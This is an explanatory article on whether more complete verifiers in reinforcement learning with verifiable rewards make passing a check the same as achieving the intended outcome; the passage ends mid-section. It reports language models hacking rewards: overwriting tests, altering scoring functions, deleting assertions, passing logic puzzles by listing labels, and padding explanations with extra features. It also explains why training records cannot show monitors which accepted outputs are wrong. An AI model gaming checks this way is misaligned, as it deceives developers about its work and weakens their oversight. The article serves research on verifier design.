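# Does passing the check become the same as achieving the outcome as AI verifiers grow more complete?

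## The claim that a complete check makes passing and achieving the same

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI language models on tasks that a computer program can grade. The model attempts a task many times, the grading program, called the verifier or the check, accepts or rejects each attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with a known one, and for coding, where a program can run the code. The verifier's verdict stands in for the outcome, which is the result that the people who set the task wanted. A model can earn the reward either by achieving the outcome or by producing an output that the verifier wrongly accepts. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the outcome does not improve with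 it.

One argument is that this problem disappears as verifiers improve. If a check accepts only the real outcome, a model can pass only by doing the task, so passing and achieving become the same. How far this is right depends on how good real checks can get and on what "the same" means.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for refining language models. Until then, the common method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model trained on people's preferences scores each answer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced the scoring model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise.

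*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs. On a mathematics problem, it must put the final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the reference. A compiler and a list of test cases check competition code. The algorithm then scores each output by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing output scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update makes the passing outputs more probable and the failing ones less so. The calculation does not take into account how an output passed. If all 16 pass, or none do, every score is zero and the model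 learns nothing from the group. Trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition.

The DeepSeek team chose rules over learned scoring models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen models hack the learned ones during large training runs. A month earlier, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the strongest version of the claim, that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. It also warns, however, that a model will aggressively exploit whatever an incomplete test suite leaves out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, reconciles the two statements: RLVR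 has no flawed reward model to hack, and its only failure mode is an output that passes without being correct. The argument for convergence is that a complete check would remove this failure mode, so passing the check would be the same as achieving the outcome.

### The argument in steps

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) divides the outputs a model could give on a task into overlapping sets. A is the set that the verifier accepts, and G is the set that achieves the outcome. H is the part of A that lies outside G, the outputs accepted in error. The expected reward is the probability that an output lands in A, averaged over tasks, and the hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that belong to H. Because the expected reward depends only on how often outputs land in A, a model that passes 90% of the time by honest work receives the same expected reward as one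 that passes 90% of the time by cheating.

With these sets the argument runs as follows.

1. RLVR rewards a model only for landing in A.
2. Every output in A either achieves the outcome or belongs to H.
3. A complete verifier leaves H empty.
4. Every accepted output therefore achieves the outcome, and a model that always passes always achieves.
5. An output that misses the outcome earns nothing, so the reward can never favour a cheat over honest work.

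The steps are valid. All the weight rests on the condition in step 3.

A "complete" check here means one that covers everything the task requires. Logicians call this property soundness and use "completeness" for the converse. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines both for a model that offers solutions and a verifier that judges them. Completeness means that a helpful model produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any adversarial model of the same class. Soundness is therefore relative to the class of adversary. A check that is sound against a weak model can fail against a stronger one that finds accepted errors the weak model never produced.

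The opposite mistake, rejecting good outputs, withholds reward the model should get. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that such errors mostly slow learning when they fall at random. But they also limit what an empty H can guarantee. Suppose a model solves every problem but writes its answers in a notation that the verifier recognises one time in ten. Training shifts it to a notation the verifier always recognises, but the model now gets only half its answers right. Reward has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 while true success has fallen from 1 to 0.5, even though the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Meeting that standard takes more than an empty H, because A and G have to coincide. (Moya and colleagues get this by assuming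 that the verifier accepts all correct responses.) Completeness alone therefore guarantees that cheating is never rewarded, but only a verifier with no errors in either direction can guarantee that more reward always means more success.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, illustrate the contrast between a sound check and a poor one with a toy experiment. The tasks ask for short programs in a language of six instructions. They generate a number of candidates and keep the one that a verifier scores highest. When the verifier runs the programs, the winner's true score rises from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. When the verifier is a simple statistical model that uses only surface features, the true score peaks at around 512 candidates and then falls to 0.104. The experiment selects among outputs and does no training. Because the true score is also measured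 by running the programs, the rise with the first verifier was almost certain, and the informative result is the fall with the statistical model.

### An example: sorting a list

Sorting numbers into increasing order is about as clear as a task can be, but writing a complete check for it still takes several attempts.

If a check tests only whether the output is in order, an empty list passes, since it contains nothing out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried out a program-repair system called GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time.

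A check that also requires the right length rejects the empty list but still accepts a row of zeros. Such errors can occur without anyone intending them. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports a learned sorting program that received six 3s and returned a 1 followed by five 3s. That output is in order and has the right length, but it is wrong because the input contained no 1.

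The next repair is to require the output to contain the same values as the input, but a subtler error can still pass. *Regular Abstractions for Array Systems* (2024), a paper on proving properties of programs automatically, checks a sorting routine against a condition that ignores how often each value occurs. It notes that the proof therefore establishes full correctness only for lists whose values all differ. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the incorrect output 1, 1, 3 is in order and has the same length and the same set of values.

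The standard specification for sorting, as given in *Loop invariants* (2012), requires the output to be in increasing order and to be a rearrangement of the input, with each element occurring as many times as before. For any list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies both requirements, so A contains only the right answer and H is empty. If the outcome is "this list, sorted", the convergence claim is true.

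People who ask for sorting usually want more than that, though. Often they want a program, and even a perfect condition on the output checks the program only on the inputs someone tries. A program that stores the answers to ten test lists passes all ten tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states more generally that passing the public tests is necessary but not sufficient for code to be correct.

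The specification also omits running time. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds the sorted one meets the specification, but twenty different numbers have more than two quintillion arrangements. Where speed matters, the check has to measure it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, does this in its optimisation tasks. It multiplies two yes-or-no terms, one for correct results and one for a greater speed-up than a reference solution achieves, so failing either gives zero. The check also needs conditions for side effects, since a program can delete the user's other files while sorting the list.

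A check can also be incomplete because an agent can interfere with the checker. Steps 1 to 5 treat A as fixed, so that the verdict depends only on the output, but an agent with access to the machine can change the verdict itself. In another of the evolution anecdotes, programs were scored on how closely their output matched target files. Once those files had gone missing, the test function gave perfect scores to the rogue program and all the others. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that language models in coding tasks have overwritten tests, altered the scoring function, deleted assertions, and ended programs early to get a passing score. Multi-step SWE guards against this by running each verifier in a separate container, on a copy of the agent's files. For the argument to work, a complete check must therefore close every route to an "accept" without the outcome, including routes that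 bypass the specification.

### Same results, same conduct or same aim

The word "converge" can mean that passing the check and pursuing the outcome give the same results on the training tasks, that they lead to the same conduct where the check is missing or different, or that they become the same aim inside the model. People easily confuse these meanings, and the five steps establish only the first.

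If a check has no errors, passing it is by definition the same as achieving the outcome. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with such a check. It used access rules that allow or block an action in each of 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to list them all and compute exactly which features of a situation account for each decision. A small language model then learned to explain the decisions. In the runs that used the exact score as the reward, the reward matched the truth by construction, so the open question was whether the model would learn anything. It did, and its average score on rules it had never seen rose from 0.731 to 0.871.

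The argument covers only outputs that the verifier judges, so it does not establish how a model will behave elsewhere. For example, a coding agent might train entirely on tasks with complete tests and then work for a customer who has none. It might have learned to make the software do what the customer wants, or it might equally have learned to find out what the tests require and satisfy that. Under complete tests, both dispositions produce acceptable programs and earn the same reward, so the reward cannot have selected between them. Without tests, they can lead to different behaviour. There is some reason for hope, since a model that has never profited from cheating has had no practice at it, and working on the task itself may be the simplest habit to learn. But these are claims about how models generalise that need to be tested by experiment.

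The claim about aims goes further still, since a model could behave well in every situation anyone has examined and still be aiming at acceptance. A game agent described in a later section shows that equal reward does not imply equal aim. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) provides some evidence on what happens inside models. It followed models through training on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and used their written reasoning, direct questions and measurements of their internal activity to track whether a model could assess its own correctness, recognise what the tests rewarded, and reason about exploiting the difference. This combination of abilities appeared before sustained hacking, predicted when hacking would start and how severe it would be, and rose and fell with misbehaviour outside coding. So a model can represent the check as something separate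 from the task before its behaviour gives much sign of it. However, the tests in that study had holes, so it leaves open whether a complete check would prevent such a representation from forming. The link to misbehaviour outside coding is also only a correlation across saved versions of the models.

### Three objections

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, contains the main objections to relying on step 3.

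One problem is coverage. The Qwen team says unit tests take few resources to run and are fairly robust but "cover only a thin layer of intent". The team also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem rules out a verifier that judges all programs correctly, but it still allows one that accepts only programs accompanied by a proof and rejects the rest, including correct ones. The practical worry about thin coverage doesn't depend on the theorem.

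Training makes any gap in a check matter more. As a model improves, it learns both to satisfy the check and to exploit the differences between the check and what its developers intended. The Qwen team regards reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimising long enough against an imperfect objective. If so, a nearly complete check may not produce nearly the right behaviour. Developers also cannot tell from the reward how close the behaviour is to what they intended. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside information about correctness, the full record of a training run looks the same whether or not the verifier accepts errors.

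The remaining objection is that for many tasks nobody can write down what a complete check would test. People often cannot state everything they expect until a bad result shows them what they left out. Checking can also take more work than producing, and *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write. The DeepSeek-R1 team succeeded with rules in mathematics but reported that dependable rewards are hard to construct for writing. In such cases the set G has no clear boundary, so it is unclear what it would mean for H to be empty. The Qwen team concludes that for coding agents, too, a perfect verifier "is not a realistic target", and that developers will have to keep rebuilding their checks as the models improve.

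## Why a small gap in the check can have a large effect

A nearly perfect check is guaranteed to produce nearly the right behaviour only if it agrees closely with the outcome on every output a model could give. Close agreement on average, over the outputs the model tends to give, does not guarantee this. A pass/fail check that accepts any wrong outputs can agree closely with the outcome only on average.

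### A guarantee for graded scores

Suppose a check gives each output a score, and the outcome also comes in degrees, such as how fast a program runs. Write V for the check's score and U for the true value, and suppose the two never differ by more than e on any output. Let B be the truly best output and S the one that the check scores highest. Then

U(B) ≤ V(B) + e ≤ V(S) + e ≤ U(S) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because S has the top score. S is therefore at most 2e worse than the best option. If a timer is never wrong by more than 0.1 seconds, the program with the shortest measured time is at most 0.2 seconds slower than the fastest one. The bound holds however hard anyone searches for a high score.

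*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a more general version. The loss is at most the amount by which the check underrates the best output plus the largest amount by which it overrates any output. If both amounts are e, the limit is again 2e. The check needs to avoid underrating only one good output, but it must avoid overrating every output, because a single large overestimate can be enough to lead to a bad choice. The paper's remedy is to score uncertain options pessimistically, which produces more underestimates but fewer overestimates, as does a verifier that rejects everything it cannot confirm.

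### Why pass or fail is different

With a pass/fail check, the verdict and the outcome are each 0 or 1, so on any output they either match or differ by 1. A single accepted error therefore makes e equal to 1, and the bound then allows a loss of 2, although the largest possible loss is 1. A model can reach that largest loss by giving the accepted error every time, which earns full reward with no success. Better tests can remove accepted errors from H, but the verdict on each remaining error is still off by 1.

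The average error, meaning the probability that the model's output lands in H, can shrink. But it depends on the model, and training changes the model. If training makes no output more than C times as likely as before, the probability of an accepted error grows at most C-fold. If that probability starts at 1 in 10,000, it stays at or below 1 in 1,000 when C is 10, but when C is 10,000 every output could be an accepted error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a related quantity, the coverage coefficient, for learned reward models. The coefficient limits how much a small average error can grow when the model moves to outputs that were rare in the data used to train the reward model.

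C cannot stay small on hard tasks. Raising a success rate from one in a million to near certainty means making right answers about a million times as likely. A training method that can do this can also multiply the probability of a wrong answer that the check accepts.

### Error rates and solve rates

Suppose a model solves a task once in 1,000,000 tries, and once in 10,000 tries it gives a wrong answer that the check accepts by mistake. In a million tries, the check accepts about 100 wrong answers and one right answer. About 99% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the check gave the correct verdict on 99.99% of all the answers.

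*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to spend computing power when verifiers are imperfect, gives the general formula. If the model is right with probability p, and the check accepts right answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, then the fraction of accepted answers that are right is pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). For a check that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 10,000, the formula gives these hacked shares:

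| Solve rate | Accepted errors as a share of passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

An error rate therefore means little without the solve rate. For accepted errors to make up only 1% of passes on the one-in-a-million task, the fault rate would have to fall to about one in 100 million. Gaps matter most on the hardest tasks, and a later section gives measurements of this pattern from coding agents.

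The scoring rule behind DeepSeek-R1 adds to the problem because it gives a pass a higher score when fewer outputs in the group pass. Each pass scores +1.73 when 4 of 16 outputs pass, as computed earlier, but +3.87 when only one does. On the one-in-a-million task, a lone pass is an accepted error about 100 times as often as it is a right answer.

The share of passes that are wrong can also be low on average but high on hard tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models a mixture of easy and hard tasks that share one imperfect verifier. For illustration, suppose that on each try a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 900 easy tasks and a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving each of 100 hard ones, and that the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model tries each task once, about 812 outputs pass and only 2 of them are wrong. If it retries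 each task until something passes, all 1,000 tasks pass and about 100 of the passes are wrong, nearly all on hard tasks.

Running an unreliable check several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't always help either. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the model is right 40% of the time, and 60% of its wrong answers are of a kind that the verifier accepts 75% of the time. With one verdict per answer, 56.1% of accepted answers are right. With a majority over very many verdicts, this drops to 50% because wrong answers of that kind always pass.

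### Random errors and repeatable errors

Two checks with the same error rate can have opposite effects on training, depending on whether the model can repeat the errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors, where every wrong output has the same chance of passing. The result depends on J, the probability that a right answer passes minus the probability that a wrong one does. While J is positive, training drives the share of wrong outputs towards zero, and the errors affect only how long that takes. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. The paper's experiments on Python tasks with artificial errors showed the same change at J = 0.

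For the one-in-a-million task, J is 0.9999 if the fault is random. Right answers always pass and any particular wrong answer almost never does, so training should eventually favour right answers, even though 99% of the early passes are wrong. This could take a very long time because right answers are so rare at the start. If the model never produces a right answer, then under this analysis training has nothing to strengthen.

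Suppose instead that one recognisable type of wrong output passes every time, and that the model gives it once in 10,000 tries. The error rate at the start is the same, but the check rewards this type exactly as it rewards right answers. Rad and colleagues show that when there are several types of correct solution, the one that was most probable at the start ends up with all the probability. The same mathematics applies to an error that always passes, because the update depends only on the check's verdicts. Here the error starts out 100 times as probable as the right answer, so it ends up with all the probability.

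In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic using flawed checks. One model reached 82.2% accuracy with a check that passed half of all wrong answers at random, compared with 85.6% with a clean check. The same model reached only 0.6% with a check that passed any output containing the word "python". Another check accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the true one. A stricter version accepted them only on one side of the true answer, yet training against it gave worse results. A check can therefore become more complete, in the sense of accepting strictly fewer errors, and still produce a worse model.

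### Hackability does not fade gradually

A theorem about reward functions leads to a similar conclusion. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of an unhackable reward, described earlier, to any pair of reward functions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a pair is unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected reward under one function while lowering it under the other.

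The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends on the current state and action. It requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, which means that for some policy, every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities gives another available policy. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies in the set identically. The result still holds when only good policies are considered, because the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the optimum also contains an open set.

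The condition is so strict because any accepted error lets reward rise while success falls. Suppose a model gives right answers 50% of the time and otherwise fails the check. Training then shifts it to 49% right answers and 2% wrong answers that the check accepts. Reward rises from 0.50 to 0.51, while success falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Such a shift can be constructed for any accepted error, however rarely the model first produced it. A check with 1,000 holes is therefore still hackable after 999 are closed. Closing the last one makes it unhackable only if the check's false rejections do not change the ranking.

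For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there are always unhackable pairs of rewards that rank the policies differently, unless all the policies behave alike. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. But if the robot can clean rooms with any probability, that reward becomes hackable too. Language models also choose their outputs by probability. A real network can reach only some of the possible policies, so the theorem may not apply to it exactly, though the 50% example needs only two policies that the network can reach.

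The theorem does not give the size of the loss or the chance that training will cause it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked, and suggest a looser definition that would ignore small losses. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a follow-up that Skalse co-wrote, finds that true performance often falls only once optimisation passes a critical point, and gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. The amount of optimisation therefore matters as well as the quality of the check.

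### When accepted errors gain share

Moya and colleagues study which way training actually moves. They follow the hacked share, q, while the model's parameters change continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, a process known as gradient flow. Outputs fall into three groups: right answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected outputs (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which points in the direction that makes the group more likely fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

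(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The dot product is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other. The double bars denote the length of a direction.

The term with q is the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of the passes, so this term is never negative, and it grows as these errors become more common. The other term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. In coding, learning to study the tests closely might have this effect, if it helps cheating much more than honest work. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs the bias, the hacked share shrinks.

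The number of right answers can rise even when q, the hacked share of passing outputs, grows. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 10% to 20%, right answers increase from 45% to 48% of all outputs. If q rises to 30% instead, right answers fall to 42%. The reward increases by the same amount in both cases.

The simplest model has one right output, one accepted error and one rejected output, with one parameter each. A softmax turns the parameters into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the condition becomes 2q − 1 > 0. Accepted errors gain share only if they already outnumber right answers among the accepted outputs. Starting with 4% accepted errors and 1% right answers, the flow goes through these stages:

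| Pass rate | Right answers | Accepted errors | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 46.6% | 93% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Right answers become more common at first, because training rewards them too, but then become rarer as accepted errors replace them. If the model instead starts with 4% right answers and 1% accepted errors, the two columns swap, and it ends up right 98.2% of the time. In the one-in-a-million example, right answers never exceed about 1 in 20,000 outputs.

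Many training recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the KL penalty). In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the starting probability of every accepted output to a given prompt by the same factor. If 80% of the accepted outputs were wrong before training, 80% would still be wrong afterward, so the penalty keeps that share from growing but does not reduce it.

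The threshold of one half applies only to this small model. Moya and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts whose responses share parameters, where the initial threshold was 25%. When wrong answers initially made up 10% of accepted responses, right answers increased along with the reward. When they initially made up 30%, right answers increased and then declined, and at 50%, right answers declined throughout. Changing only the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or prevent it, because shared parameters link what the model learns from rejected responses to what it learns from accepted ones.

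Real test suites can fall on the safe side of the threshold. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of weak test suites, found that the share of accepted errors fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two. Even so, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to code with real bugs. This was concentrated on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance, a pattern that an average over all tasks would have hidden.

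The growth condition assumes a fixed verifier, so it does not cover runs in which developers add tests partway through. It also assumes exact, continuous updates, whereas real training takes finite steps based on a sample of outputs. Finally, it assumes that the verifier never rejects a right answer. If the verifier does, the condition still describes the mix of accepted outputs, but total correctness can change for other reasons. The condition applies only to the current parameters, so growth at one moment does not imply growth later. Gupta and Joshi still list a theory of repeatable errors under group-based scoring, the method most developers use, as the field's largest gap.

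### What the training record cannot reveal

In the two softmax runs, reward rises along the same curve, although one model ends up almost always right and the other almost always wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, including every prompt, output, verdict and gradient, is also the same whether all accepted outputs are right or some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so two runs with the same random choices are identical at every step. An alarm that relies on the record alone will therefore go off as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some.

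Knowing that some accepted outputs are wrong does not help a monitor identify which ones. Any labelling of the accepted outputs as right or wrong fits the record just as well as the same labelling with every label reversed, so whatever the monitor concludes about a particular output is wrong under one of the two.

For the same reason, selective removal, making accepted errors rarer without making right answers rarer, cannot be guaranteed. An update that achieves this under one labelling makes right answers rarer when the labels are reversed, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee success under both. More verdicts from the same verifier cannot provide that guarantee, and neither can the KL penalty, which limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

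These results rule out guarantees, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. Someone who knows what the task requires can read an accepted output and see that it is wrong, which is information the record does not contain. Moya and colleagues base their correction on audits of this kind, which a later section discusses among the safety strategies.

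## Experiments that train against a faulty check and against a better one

A training record does not show which accepted outputs are wrong, so an experiment on a faulty check needs a second, better check that scores the same outputs without affecting training. Researchers have built such pairs of checks for logic puzzles, access rules and mathematics, which let them compare a model's reward with a measure closer to the outcome.

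### A rule or a list of cases

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* tests the convergence claim most directly. It trained two copies of one model on the same tasks and changed only the check. In each task, the model reads facts about some trains and their cars, including which trains go east and which go west, and must write a short logical rule that explains the difference. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

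The simpler check runs the answer as a logic program and compares the resulting labels with the given ones. It accepts the rule about red cars, but it also accepts the bare statement that train0 goes east, which only repeats a label. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains, however many there are. Comparing the wording of an answer with a reference rule would not solve this, because there are many ways to write the same rule.

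The stricter check renames every object before it runs the answer. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that includes train0 matches nothing. The paper calls this isomorphic verification because the original and renamed tasks have the same logical structure. An answer that passes the label check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut.

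The researchers looked for shortcuts in existing models, using 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano used shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks, on 37 of the 250 in the second-easiest tier and on none of the easiest. GPT-5-mini used them on no tasks at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, where it also solved far more tasks without shortcuts. Some shortcuts looked like rules. In one, GPT-5 listed particular cars and wrote that a train goes east if it has any of them.

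Models trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, gave no shortcuts. This contrast is only suggestive, since the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR gave none either. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 offer a more informative comparison. Olmo 3.1 had a longer run of the same kind of training and gave 13 shortcuts, while Olmo 3 gave none.

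To test the cause directly, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 for about 500 steps with the model's standard RLVR recipe. One copy's reward came from the label check and the other's from the renaming check. The researchers scored both runs with both checks, and the highest possible reward was 10.

In the run with the label check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renaming check, the difference stayed near zero throughout.

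During the first half of the run trained against the faulty check, evaluating the model with the better check would have revealed almost nothing wrong. When the model later took shortcuts, it didn't lose what it had already learned, but its score on real rules stopped improving while the reward kept rising.

This is good evidence for the narrow form of the convergence claim, which concerns results on the training tasks. The model, data and algorithm were the same in both runs, and repairing one gap removed the behaviour that the gap had rewarded. But the researchers already knew the shortcut when they wrote the check that stops it. The renaming check also has a gap. It leaves attributes unchanged, so it would accept a list that identifies each eastbound train by its description, such as one with a short red car and a long blue one, or one with three green cars. No third check measured whether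 the rules in the stricter run were the intended ones, so the near-zero difference shows only that lists of names disappeared. The comparison also covers only two runs on one family of puzzles.

### Explanations with a computable true score

Arunkumar and colleagues don't need a third check because they chose a task where a program can compute the true score. In their access-rule experiment, each of the 124,416 situations combines ten features, such as the tool that an AI agent wants to use, the user's role, and whether a message contains personal data. The model receives the situation, the rules, and the decision to allow or block the action, then writes two to four sentences explaining that decision.

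A good explanation cites the features that account for the decision and leaves out the rest. The researchers define this exactly. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them forces the same decision whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. By going through all the situations, a program can find every minimal sufficient set. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to any of these sets. Recall, R, is the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation covers. The exact reward is

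2PR / (P + R),

less penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features, three of which form a complete reason while the other five are irrelevant, has P = 3/8 and R = 1, and scores about 0.55.

The researchers then degraded this reward in seven ways. An outcome-only check tests only whether the explanation names the right decision. A sufficiency check measures how far the cited features are enough to force the decision, and a recall-only check uses R and ignores P. A noisy check randomly changes which features count as cited. Of the remaining three, one treats related features as the same feature, one uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing, and one uses a language model to identify the cited features. For each check, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps from the same starting point. They also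 scored every output with the exact reward, without using that score in training.

They also measured the checks without training any model. Selection error is the probability that a check prefers the worse of two explanations whose true scores differ, with a tie counting as half. A perfect check has a selection error of 0, and choosing at random gives 0.5. Bias is the average amount by which a check scores explanations too high (an optimistic check) or too low (a pessimistic one). The table gives both measures and the true score on access rules the model had not trained on, which was 0.731 at the start. Two values in the last column come from two runs.

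| Check used in training | Selection error | Bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as reader | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Related features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
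| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |

Exact training raised the true score to a mean of 0.871. Training with the sufficiency check lowered it to 0.667, even though the check scored the same final explanations at 0.940. The model had learned to cite unnecessary features. Citing an extra feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the safest way to pass is to cite nearly every feature. The eight-feature example above comes from the end of this run, and the sufficiency check gave it a perfect score of 1. Over the two runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations became about ten words shorter, so a monitor that looked for long-winded answers would have missed the problem.

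The outcome-only check failed in a different way. Almost every output named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight outputs in the group earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. The model's true score ended at 0.714, about where it began. The check judged the decision word without error but ignored the reasons, which were the point of the task. The score can still drift in such a run. In a later repeat with different software, one outcome-only run scored 0.094 below the matching run with the exact reward, while its own reward stayed at its maximum.

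Some checks did little harm even though their scores were badly wrong. By the end of training, the check with a missing rule was scoring explanations more than 0.3 too low, yet the model did about as well as with the exact reward. This is because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each output's score, so an error that lowers every score by the same amount cancels out. An error that reverses the order of two outputs does change which of them the model learns to repeat, and selection error counts these reversals.

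The direction of a check's bias affects what a model learns from training. An optimistic check scores some kind of output higher than it deserves, and training pushes the model to produce more of that kind if it can. A pessimistic check scores good outputs too low, which wastes part of the training signal but doesn't reward any particular bad habit.

The table alone doesn't show this difference, since 15% noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency check. To account for how much training happened, the researchers multiply selection error by the fraction of steps in which the outputs received different scores. In the first sufficiency run, this gives 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.114. Across the optimistic checks, the loss in true score was about 1.81 times this product. That predicts a loss of 0.21 for the first sufficiency run, and the actual loss was 0.20. For the pessimistic checks, the multiplier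 was only 0.77. This fit came after the runs it describes, and it underestimates the outcome-only loss by about half.

The size of the damage also failed to replicate. Ten further runs used different software and a range of settings, and two of them used a second starting seed. The sufficiency check lowered the true score compared with exact training in every run, but by between 0.017 and 0.096, against 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. As predicted, a weaker model that the sufficiency check had barely affected lost 0.087 once it started from a higher level of skill. None of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show what much larger ones would do.

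Two other results show the limits of an exact reward. In the first, a run using an earlier training recipe that did not cap the size of updates collapsed to a true score of about 0.40, even though the exact reward left no accepted errors to exploit. In the second, the researchers tested their trained models on five real access policies, and the padding model had the highest combined precision and recall of the six models compared, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. The program computes the scoring formula correctly, but on those policies the formula hardly penalises padding.

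### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

Developers usually cannot compute a true score, so they try to make their checks more accurate. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried this for mathematics in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. More than 99% of the answers that the usual rule-based checks accept are right. But these checks also reject about 14% of correct answers, because their rules fail to match equivalent forms such as 3 hours and 180 minutes. The problem grows as models improve, since stronger models solve harder questions whose answers take more varied forms.

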